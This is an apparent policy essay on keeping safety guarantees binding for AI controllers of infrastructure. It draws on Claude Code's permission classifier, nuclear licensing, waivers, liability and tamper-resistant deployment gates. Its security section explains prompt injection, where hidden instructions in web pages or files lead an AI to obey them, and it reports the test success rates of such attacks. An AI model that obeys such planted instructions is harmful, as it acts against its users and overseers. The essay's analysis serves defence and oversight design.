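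By then many users had stopped checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users had also written standing rules to approve some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

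For the experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one of its requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Someone approving every command from the grid dispatcher, which acts every five minutes, would reach 50 requests in just over four hours.

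The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. A trained dispatcher responsible for a city's electricity would probably do better. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with human approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker, because an AI graded the harm and differences in users and tasks may explain the gap.

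Money and convenience were among the reasons for the change. At business customers that adopted the classifier, its users completed about 25 per cent more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Google's staff had made much the same complaint about vetting the cooling AI's recommendations.

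The change still meets several of the conditions for a recalibration. Anthropic measured rare failures directly, had outside firms attack the classifier, and let users switch back. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, the classifier missed 12 per cent of synthetic attacks, and 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements. But Anthropic chose the tests and published the results for its own product, and it set no maximum acceptable risk. It asked whether the classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests, who was by then a very poor safeguard. A regulator that accepted this kind of comparison for a power grid could approve each new safeguard for being better than a neglected old one, without checking whether it was safe enough.

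The new default removed a safeguard for users who had been reading every request, but it could add one for users who had switched the checks off. The new mode also ignores users' broadest standing rules, because those would let commands skip the classifier.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves, even though people in an experiment missed more than 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. It also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. People may be reasonably good at judging a few large decisions and poor at judging hundreds of small ones. On the grid, that would favour having people review changes to the specification and leaving individual commands to the decision module.

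### Security without a successful attack

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and an AI that reads it obeys them. Rehberger argues that AI models do not follow their instructions reliably, yet companies increasingly let their output trigger actions with real consequences. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies in his view confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", and they lower their guard or drop human oversight.

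The reasoning he criticises is the same as inferring a low blackout risk from a few years without one. A quiet period is even weaker evidence about attacks than about storms or equipment failures, because an attacker chooses when to strike and may wait until the AI controls something valuable. The parallel with NASA is incomplete, though, because NASA had a standard to depart from, whereas many companies that deploy AI agents never had a written limit on how often an attack may succeed.

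Some developers have since started to measure the danger. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models protected by the classifier. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, was 5.83 per cent. Because ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, it is safer to count only the 72 scenarios when estimating the risk to the Claude models. By the rule of 3/*n*, that puts the success rate below about 4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound would be about 0.4 per cent if all 720 attempts were independent. Both figures assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

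### Driverless taxis on freeways

Driverless taxis are closer to infrastructure, because they are heavy machines on public roads and regulators can restrict where they go. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had extended its service to freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. In the terms used for the grid, it had added environments in which the car was allowed to operate. Waymo says it expands in stages, with trials on closed courses and then on public roads.

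In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because a software fault could send them into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) amended Waymo's permit to ban it from the state's freeways, after three of its cars had entered an active construction closure near San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV found that the cars kept entering such zones despite corrective measures. This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

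Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall, although it had not yet finished the remedy. It said the incidents in closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries. This means the DMV withdrew the permission in response to near misses, before anyone was hurt. Its task may have been easier than a grid regulator's would be, because other drivers can see and film a taxi in the wrong place.

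Waymo also found a limit hard to restore after a failure. In late 2025 it updated its software to stop its taxis from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are asking whether the update failed, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers in comparable conditions. Even if that is true on average, the cars can still handle a particular situation badly.

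None of this shows that Waymo put revenue ahead of safety. Freeway trips make the service more useful and presumably earn more money, but the company could also have believed its cars were ready.

In September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in Cybercabs, two-seat taxis without steering wheels or brake pedals, so a passenger can't take over in an emergency. Tesla had itself certified that the cars met federal rules. A day after the launch, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether they did and said it would audit the data behind the certification. Tesla's shares fell by more than 5 per cent on the news, reversing much of the previous day's gain (Condon, 2026, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*). Opening an investigation doesn't establish a violation, and a steering wheel is of limited use to a passenger who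 isn't watching the road. But the agency announced the audit after the public had started riding in the cars, when stopping would already be expensive for Tesla.

### AI in plants and grids

In industrial control, the clearest recent evidence is official advice. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine security agencies from seven countries advise owners of critical infrastructure on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical processes. The agencies warn at the start that models of a process can drift over time and that safety procedures can be bypassed.

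If a chemical plant changes its raw materials, an AI trained on the old ones may become less accurate, and a proof about the old process would no longer cover the new one. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may overlook dangers it misses and may forget how to run the equipment by hand. The human backup would then be weaker even though the written emergency procedure had not changed. False alarms from an AI can also distract staff and cause further mistakes.

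These warnings do not count what has actually gone wrong. The agencies' list of established and possible uses suggests that much of the AI in plants has so little authority that there are few guarantees to relax. The systems they describe close to the machinery are mostly small predictive models that spot unusual readings, balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state. At higher levels of the plant, AI forecasts maintenance and advises staff. Companies typically use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in their business offices.

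### Slow adoption as a restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this caution to last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that safety concerns, often backed by regulation, strongly limit how fast AI can spread into work where mistakes are costly. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads could be only a little larger than the last.

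The agencies' description of industrial AI and California's decision to take Waymo off its freeways both fit this view. Coding agents, which face no comparable regulator, went from asking permission for every action to having their actions reviewed automatically by default within the same year.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests the opposite. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models spread slowly, but hospitals had adopted this one before anybody found the flaw.

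Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also concerns how soon AI enters dangerous work, but the worry is that guarantees will be relaxed once it is in use. A grid company could wait 20 years to install an AI dispatcher and apply for a higher line limit a year later. Slow adoption would give regulators time to prepare for that request if the rules stay in force. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the EU's AI Act as one restraint on adoption, but the European Commission has since proposed delaying the parts that would cover such a dispatcher.

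## Which laws and institutions have kept safety limits binding?

Google could widen the limits on its cooling controller without outside approval, but Waymo needed a permit from California to use the state's freeways. Lawmakers have tried several ways to stop operators from relaxing limits on their own and to penalize breaches. The most detailed is the set of operating limits for American nuclear plants.

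### Limits with a deadline attached

Every American power reactor runs under technical specifications, which are operating limits written into its licence. The federal rule, *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (eCFR), requires operators to derive them from the plant's safety analysis. The specifications include safety limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and investigate the cause. The reactor may not restart until the NRC agrees.

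Limiting conditions for operation specify which equipment must work while a nuclear reactor is running, and if one isn't met, the operator has a limited time to respond. In an example from the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, part of a safety system fails and the operator has seven days to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the operator must shut the reactor down within 6 hours and have it cold within 36.

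The rule also covers the assumptions behind the safety analysis. If the analysis of an accident assumes the plant starts from a certain state, the licence must contain a limiting condition that keeps the plant in that state. Applied to the grid, the rule would turn parts of the world model into licence conditions. Suppose the proof for the AI dispatcher assumes working temperature sensors and 50 MW of battery reserve. If either were lost, the company would have, say, four hours before it had to hand control to the backup and cut the line's limit from 500 to 450 MW.

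The forced shutdown is a much stronger deterrent than the fines. The NRC proposed $188,000 in civil penalties in 2024 across all the companies it licenses. The total for 2025 was $203,400, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). A 1,000 MW reactor selling power at $33.74 per megawatt-hour, the average PJM price in 2024, loses about $810,000 for each day it stands idle, which is more than the nationwide total of fines in either year.

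But the time limit starts only when somebody finds the fault. In 2001 the NRC suspected that several reactors had cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. It wanted inspections by the end of the year, which required shutting the reactors down. NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but then let it run until February 2002. Workers later discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The plant's licence allowed no such leak. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

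The reactors with faulty Crossflow meters exceeded their licensed power for years without consequence. An automatic penalty gives an operator a reason not to check its measurements too carefully, so a grid regulator would need some sensors of its own.

### Which changes need permission

Nuclear operators change their plants too often for the NRC to review every change. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* requires an operator to get approval before changing the technical specifications or making any other change that meets one of eight criteria. These include "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, and the possibility of a new type of accident. For each change made without approval, the operator must record why none was needed, and it must send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every two years.

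Under another criterion, an operator may switch to a different method of analysis only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose, and may adjust its existing method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious. A similar rule would have required JPMorgan to get its regulator's approval before making the model change that halved its measured risk.

The threshold used to be stricter. Under the older test, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" (Federal Register, 1998). The NRC (1999) replaced that test with the present wording. The change was reasonable, because almost any modification slightly raises the probability of some accident.

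However, small increases can add up, because the operator compares each change with the current safety report, which already includes earlier changes. Under industry guidance accepted by the NRC, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident counts as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current estimate and the legal limit. Ten successive changes that each used the full tenth would use up 65 per cent of the original gap without the operator submitting a single application. A grid regulator could prevent this by requiring a full review once the total change since the original specification passes a set amount.

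In July 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing the rule further. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use a probabilistic risk model to show that an increase is minimal. They could use only a model that covers the whole change and that the NRC has accepted for an earlier application. They would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection.

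The second part of the proposal matters more for AI controllers. An operator could change some methods of analysis without approval if it followed a checking procedure that the NRC had approved for that method. The NRC would then judge the procedure instead of each new model. There is a good argument for this, since an operator may now need a licence amendment just because a more accurate tool departs from an old one, and designers of new reactors expect to improve their models as operating data come in. But the company running the procedure would also profit from a favourable result. A grid regulator that adopted this approach could require the company to run the old and new models side by side and explain any fall in the estimated risk.

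The NRC estimates that the whole package, which contains many other measures, would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package would strip out "unnecessary conservatism" and expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Technical specifications bind a plant's operator, but the government can still change the rules.

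### Waivers that expire

Sometimes obeying a safety limit is more dangerous than breaking it for a day or two. If a pump needs three more hours of repair when the deadline arrives, for example, the operator would have to shut down the reactor, even during a storm when the grid is short of power. In such cases the NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, a promise not to punish a specific breach for a set time.

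The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), a chapter of its enforcement manual, sets the conditions:

- The operator could not reasonably have avoided the problem, and there is no time to amend the licence.
- The notice never permits operation beyond a safety limit, and it does not cover planned maintenance.
- The operator takes extra precautions, so that the breach causes no net increase in radiological risk. NRC staff make their own estimate of the risk.
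- Requests for more than five days "should be rare". When the notice expires, the operator must comply again, even if the NRC is still considering an amendment.
- The operator files a written request within two working days of asking by telephone, and the NRC's written answer becomes public.

NASA's waivers of the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters lacked most of these features.

These waivers appear to have stayed rare. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 17 notices in 2000 and 20 in 2003, but only 24 in total from 2015 through 2025. Outsiders can also use it to spot plants that receive waivers repeatedly. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas received eight between 2007 and 2024, and the NRC refused it another in 2013.

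That refusal is one of only two on the list. NRC staff discuss problems with operators informally before they apply and keep no record if an operator decides not to, so the low number does not prove that the NRC agrees too easily. The list also omits breaches that the NRC tolerates in other ways. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a critical presentation from the nuclear plant monitoring group EFMR, argues that no comparable analysis takes place in those cases.

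Operators can also avoid asking for waivers by getting longer deadlines in advance. Under a programme of risk-informed completion times, an operator uses a probabilistic model to calculate how long it may run with a piece of equipment out of service. TSTF's *Provide Risk Informed Extended Completion Times*, an industry proposal, names the South Texas Project as the first plant to get approval, in July 2007. The calculation is roughly

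*T* = *B* / (*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the usual yearly risk of damage to the reactor core, *R*<sub>1</sub> is the risk with the equipment out of service, and *B* is the extra risk allowed for the outage. The industry's guidance sets *B* at 1 in 100,000. Suppose a failed pump raises the yearly risk from 2 to 32 in 100,000. The operator may then keep the pump out of service for a thirtieth of a year, or 12 days, instead of the usual seven. If a more optimistic model halves the estimated increase in risk, the operator gets 24 days.

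The NRC limits how much an operator can gain from optimistic modelling. No equipment outage may exceed 30 days, whatever the model's result, and the operator must recalculate the deadline if other equipment fails, which can shorten it. New modelling methods need approval unless the NRC has already accepted them for general use. The NRC has also intervened when the programme seemed too loose. In 2016 it suspended its 2012 approval of the standard version, after staff reviewing applications from individual plants found problems with it. It accepted a revised version in 2018.

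Still, the programme allows much more risk than a single waiver. The NRC's guideline for a notice of enforcement discretion is an added risk of 5 in 10 million, which would give the operator in the example only about 15 hours. Some outages that would once have needed a waiver now count as normal operation, so a regulator should count the hours operators spend beyond the ordinary deadline as well as the waivers. The programme does not explain most of the fall in notices, since the NRC issued only two in 2004, three years before the first plant joined.

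The regulator could electronically sign a temporary waiver for the grid dispatcher. The decision module would accept it for 12 hours, after which the strict limit would return automatically. A public register would show the total hours under waiver and the extra risk.

### Limits that can only tighten

An anti-backsliding rule restricts the regulator as well as the operator. Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits what it discharges and normally lasts five years. Since 1987, the Act has generally barred regulators from renewing a permit with weaker limits than before.

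Congress allowed exceptions. A regulator may loosen a limit if the plant has changed substantially, or if something outside the operator's control has made the limit unachievable and there is no reasonable remedy. An operator may also get relief if it installed the required treatment equipment, ran it properly and still missed the limit. New information, other than revised regulations, guidance or test methods, can also justify a weaker limit if it would have done so when the regulator issued the permit. Even under an exception, the new limit must not cause a breach of water-quality standards.

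A similar clause for the grid would let the company seek a higher limit after measuring how hot its lines get, but a new way of calculating risk would not be enough to justify one. The clause would also stop the limit from rising gradually from 500 to 552 MW, because each renewal would have to be at least as strict as the last unless an exception applied.

The pollution prevented by the Clean Water Act's anti-backsliding rule is hard to estimate, because nobody knows what permits regulators would have issued without it. A similar rule for household appliances has held up in court. In January 2001, the Department of Energy required new central air conditioners to be 30 per cent more efficient than the existing standard. The next administration tried to reduce this to 20 per cent before the requirement took effect, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the law did not allow it. Anti-backsliding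 rules are unusual because they can prevent a new government from weakening a limit unless the legislature changes the law.

Rules against loosening safety limits protect only the written limit, so a regulator can still weaken enforcement by inspecting less often. These rules can also discourage strict limits in the first place. A company that knows it can rarely get a limit loosened will fight for a lenient one at the start, and it may hide how much stricter a limit it could meet.

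### An owner with no stake in output

If the body that decides whether an exception applies benefits from cheap power, it may be too willing to agree. A government that has promised low inflation faces a similar conflict, because it can gain by cutting interest rates before an election. Time inconsistency creates the same temptation for the grid company once it has its licence. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that a society could do better by giving control of monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

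Alesina and Summers tested the general idea in 1993 by comparing rich countries. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth or higher unemployment. This is encouraging but only a correlation. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries with strong political opposition to inflation, especially from their financial sectors, tend to have both independent central banks and stable prices.

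Legal independence may also have little effect in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that it did not predict inflation in developing countries, but that inflation was higher where governments often replaced their central bank governors. Turkey's president dismissed the central bank's governor in March 2021, two days after the bank raised interest rates sharply. The bank then cut rates, and inflation passed 80 per cent the following year, although rising world energy prices contributed.

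For the grid, parliament could set the tolerance, much as some governments set an inflation target. A separate body would own the specification and the world model and decide whether new evidence justified a change. Its members would serve long fixed terms, and its funding would come from a levy that did not depend on how much power was sold.

Such a body would be harder to hold to account than a central bank. Inflation figures come out every month, but a grid might run for decades before a blackout revealed that the limits were too loose, so the body would have to publish measurements of near-overloads. It might also be too strict, because people would blame it for a blackout but not for high electricity bills. Publishing the shadow price of each limit would make the cost of strictness visible.

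The NRC has long had an independent adviser of this kind, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. By law, the committee advises it on reactor hazards and the adequacy of safety standards, but it cannot block a decision. In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule that directs the committee's attention to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the rule, and focusing scarce expertise on hard problems makes sense. But if advisers look mainly at what is new, they may never review a 2 per cent increase that resembles last year's.

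### Liability and insurance

In the earlier example, the higher line limit stops being profitable once the company has to bear about £400 million of the damage from a £1 billion blackout. Suppose the law makes the company liable for the full £1 billion, but the company has only £200 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the extra risk costs it about £2 million a year, half of what the higher limit saves. Economists call a company judgement-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might award.

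Liability for disasters has pushed large utilities into bankruptcy or state control. PG&E, a California power company, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because it faced claims that could exceed $30 billion after a series of wildfires. One of its transmission lines had started a fire that killed 85 people. Japanese law set no limit on what Tepco owed for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, but the company could not pay, and the state took control of it and financed the compensation.

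In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains. Victims can get compensation quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage. The insurance pool now holds about $16 billion, while the official cost estimate for Fukushima, including clean-up and decommissioning, is well over $150 billion.

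Kierans and colleagues suggest offering companies that develop advanced AI a liability cap in return for certified safety practices. For the grid company, a cap below £400 million would leave the higher limit profitable. The law could avoid this by applying the cap only while the company stays within its original specification. An operator that relaxed its limits without approval, or bypassed the decision module, would then face unlimited claims.

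Compulsory insurance could help with the judgement-proof problem. If an insurer covered the full £1 billion and priced the risk accurately, the higher limit would add £9.9 million to the yearly premium. Managers would pay for the risk immediately, even if they planned to leave long before a blackout. But the insurer would need to notice the change and know how it affected the risk, and an insurer could learn very little about that from decades without a blackout.

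The nuclear industry gets some of that information from inspections. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and rate each plant. The ratings are confidential, but the industry's mutual insurer reportedly uses them to set premiums. The companies have a strong reason to be honest with one another because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and under the Price-Anderson system every operator contributes to the compensation.

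Outsiders can't easily judge how much INPO's ratings affect premiums or safety. Peer pressure has limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left. The threat of regulation seems to have given the peer reviews much of their force. Regional grid companies could copy the arrangement easily, because they seldom compete and many might use the same AI.

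In late 2025, several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, sought permission from state regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Standard clauses excluding generative AI became available for American business liability policies in January 2026. Some insurers worry that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. However, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have covered losses caused by faulty AI tools since 2025. These policies mostly concern chatbots and office software. An AI grid dispatcher with an audited specification might be easier to insure, since the insurer would at least know what the system was supposed to do.

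Courts can also act when safety standards slip across a whole industry. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver and cargo was lost. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found the owner negligent because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a grid company could not defend a small safety margin merely by showing that neighbouring companies had cut theirs too. However, courts rule after the damage is done, and proving what caused a blackout may take years.

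### When a limit is too rigid

A binding safety limit can cause harm. An NRC analysis examined reactors that were required to shut down because their emergency cooling was degraded. Shutting down can disrupt the normal flow of water that removes the reactor's heat, at a time when the emergency system is least able to help. In the data, this flow failed about 0.58 times per reactor per year, or about a 1.1 per cent chance in any week of operation. Counting only this danger, an immediate shutdown would be riskier than a week of repairs at full power if it had more than a 1.1 per cent chance of causing the same failure. The NRC's analysts recognised that their results depended on how likely a shutdown was to cause that failure.

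A grid limit could fail in the same way. If one broken sensor forced a handover to the backup during a winter storm, the handover might cause the blackout that the limit was meant to prevent. The regulator could reduce this danger by giving the company time to make repairs and testing the handover under difficult conditions before approving the rule.

Strict limits can also push people towards systems with weaker guarantees, much as many users of Claude Code switched off its permission checks. A grid company frustrated by its certified dispatcher might move decisions to battery software that the certificate does not cover. Large customers might leave the grid and use an unverified AI to run their own generators.

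Nuclear developers already have another route, through the Department of Energy's experimental reactors. In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets developers use results from such projects when they apply for a commercial licence. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This is a sensible compromise if the NRC examines the differences carefully, because it lets developers build up evidence without carrying the department's looser rules into commercial operation.

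### Which pressure each design resists

| Design | Pressure it resists best | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic consequences | An operator's wish to keep earning after a breach | Faults that nobody looks for; bad instruments |
| Prior approval of changes | Quiet edits to the equipment or the model | Many small changes, each below the threshold |
| Expiring, published waivers | Exceptions that become routine | Longer deadlines written into the normal rules |
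| Anti-backsliding law | Lobbying at each renewal; a new government | Weak enforcement; a lenient first limit |
| Independent owner | Short-term political and commercial gain | Dismissals, budget cuts and a narrower remit |
| Liability and insurance | The temptation to leave others with the damage | Bankruptcy, caps and risks that insurers cannot price |

For a certified grid controller, automatic consequences and expiring waivers look like the best place to start. They have worked for decades in an industry with similar incentives, and a regulator can introduce them through a licence. Liability is weaker because the company could not pay for the worst blackouts. An anti-backsliding law offers the most protection against a regulator or minister who wants cheaper power quickly, but it would make a mistake in the first limits very hard to undo, so it should wait until trials have shown that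 those limits are roughly right.

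## What can be built into the system to make a guarantee hard to relax or not worth relaxing?

A licence condition is enforced only if somebody notices a breach and acts on it. Engineers could build some of the same rules into the control system, so that an AI dispatcher without a valid certificate would not run. They could also design the system so that the company gains less by loosening the system's limits. Both approaches have precedents, though mostly outside power grids.

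### A gate that checks what is running

A certificate applies to only one combination of controller, world model and specification. In her revised thesis for the British programme, Ammann points out that outsiders need good reason to trust that a proof is about the system in front of them "and not some other system". A deployment gate could supply that reason, for example on the grid.

1. A program computes a fingerprint of the controller, the world model and the specification. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character of a file.
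2. The certificate lists these fingerprints.
3. Before the controller starts, the gate computes the fingerprints again from the files on the control-room computer and runs the verifier on the certificate.
4. If everything matches, the controller starts. Otherwise the backup controller runs the grid.

The gate would catch changes to assumptions that leave the mathematics intact. In the self-driving example, an engineer could raise the assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² without a new proof. The fingerprint of the world model would then no longer match, and the gate would keep the system from starting until somebody issued a certificate for the new value. Weather forecasts and fuel prices change too often to certify every new value, so the specification would have to give a permitted range for each, and the proof would have to hold across the whole range.

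Amazon already reruns its correctness proofs for parts of s2n, its library for encrypting internet connections, each time a programmer changes the code. In 2018, engineers from Amazon and the verification company Galois described how they had built these proofs. The reruns are automatic, and a failed proof shows up in the same way as a failed test. Most changes need no human work on the proof.

Amazon's use of continuous proving shows that it is practical for small, critical pieces of software. It is weaker evidence that the method withstands financial pressure, because Amazon has little to gain from weaker encryption and the specification comes largely from public standards. Amazon also runs the checks itself and could switch them off. A grid company could gain £4 million a year from a looser specification, so it should not be the only party that can change the checks.

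### Signatures and a public log

The gate enforces whatever specification it holds, so the company alone must not be able to replace it. Suppose five parties each hold a cryptographic key: the company, the regulator, the independent body that owns the specification, a neighbouring grid operator and a consumer organisation. The gate accepts a looser specification only if four of them have signed it. One absent or stubborn party can't block a sensible change, but the company needs three others to agree. The internet's address system has a similar arrangement for its master key, which staff can use only when at least three of seven designated outsiders are present.

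Tightening the limits could require fewer signatures, because a computer can check whether a change is a tightening. A new specification is at least as strict as the old one if every controller that meets the new one also meets the old one. If the company submitted a proof of this, the gate would require only two signatures. A similar check works for world models, since a new model must allow for everything the old one did. Even a tightening should need more than one signature, because a limit set by mistake or out of malice could force the grid onto its backup for no reason.

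Website security offers a precedent for a public log. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and issued false certificates that let them impersonate Google. Browser makers responded over the following years by supporting public logs of website certificates. Each log is append-only, so outsiders can detect any attempt to delete or rewrite an entry. Chrome and other major browsers now reject certificates without evidence of logging. Website owners therefore don't have to rely on certificate companies to report their own mistakes.

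The grid's gate could likewise reject any specification that had not been in a public log for, say, 30 days. The log could also show the total change since the first version. When the company proposed raising its line limit from 541 to 552 MW, readers would see the total increase of 52 MW from the original 500 as well as the latest 11.

Publishing everything would help attackers, who could look up which failures the grid is least able to survive. The company could instead publish the tolerance, the limits and the fingerprints, and show the full world model only to auditors. Ammann also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but she notes that adapting them to this purpose needs more work.

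### Certificates that expire

A permanent approval favours whoever benefits from the current limit, because a mistake stays in force until somebody corrects it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend short-term certificates, which require a company to keep producing evidence for its higher limit. If it doesn't, the system moves to a safe mode.

The gate could set each certificate's risk tolerance in proportion to its term, so that nobody could take on more total risk by renewing more often. With a yearly tolerance of 1 in 10,000, each monthly certificate would allow a risk of at most 1 in 120,000.

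Expiry also creates a new way for infrastructure to fail. In December 2018, an expired certificate in software from the equipment maker Ericsson cut off mobile data for millions of people in Britain and Japan, even though nothing else was wrong with the networks. A grid company should therefore renew its certificate well before the deadline, and the backup should be able to run the grid for weeks. Without a good backup, the regulator would have to choose on the last day between accepting a weak certificate and risking a blackout, and it would probably accept the certificate.

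### Locks in the hardware

All of these checks are software on the company's computers, so an administrator could replace the gate with a program that approves everything. Hardware could make this harder.

The most developed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two components to the specialised chips that run AI. A "guarantee processor" monitors how the chip is used and checks that use against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from physical tampering. The rules can change over time, which makes the design flexible, but someone has to decide who may update them.

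*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, examines the technical options, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025) covers uses in international agreements. The designs are aimed at the development and use of advanced AI, not at power grids. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes a use that a grid regulator would also want, in which the owner of a data centre could prove that nobody had altered the software it hosts.

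FlexHEG is still a proposal, and no chip with the full design appears to be on sale. Many ordinary computers already have a simpler version, a security chip that records fingerprints of the software they load. The weak point is physical access. In 2025, academic researchers broke the protections of secure processors from major manufacturers by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to the machine. A grid company would have physical access to the machines in its own control room every day.

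The company could also leave the gate alone and send commands around it. To prevent this, the equipment in each substation could accept only commands signed by the decision module. Crews would still need manual controls for repairs, and the company could use those to overload its lines, but it would have to send people to substations hour after hour, which would be slow and leave many witnesses. Installing this equipment in old substations would take years, and until that was finished the signatures would protect only part of the grid.

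A lock cannot ensure that the world model is accurate. If the company's sensors read a line's temperature as lower than it is, a tamper-proof gate will still run a controller that overheats the line.

### Why workers disable machine guards

Factories have long experience with safeguards that slow people down. Many machines have a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. The switch detects a metal part on the door, called an actuator. A worker can run the machine with the door open by inserting a spare actuator into the switch, or by unscrewing the one on the door and inserting that. Switch makers supply single-use screws to prevent this, but machine makers usually don't use them, according to *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV).

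Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, estimated from 940 questionnaires from safety experts that workers in German metalworking had permanently disabled 14 per cent of protective devices and temporarily disabled another 23 per cent. They also examined 202 cases in detail. Some machines could not be set up or maintained without disabling a guard. Workers who disabled guards worked faster, often faced no consequences and seriously underestimated the danger.

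*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, a 2020 Canadian study, reports that half of the machines with bypassed guards in the same German project had a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. The study concludes that buying a marked machine does not ensure that people will leave its guards alone. A certificate for a grid dispatcher would have the same limitation if it described the system only as delivered.

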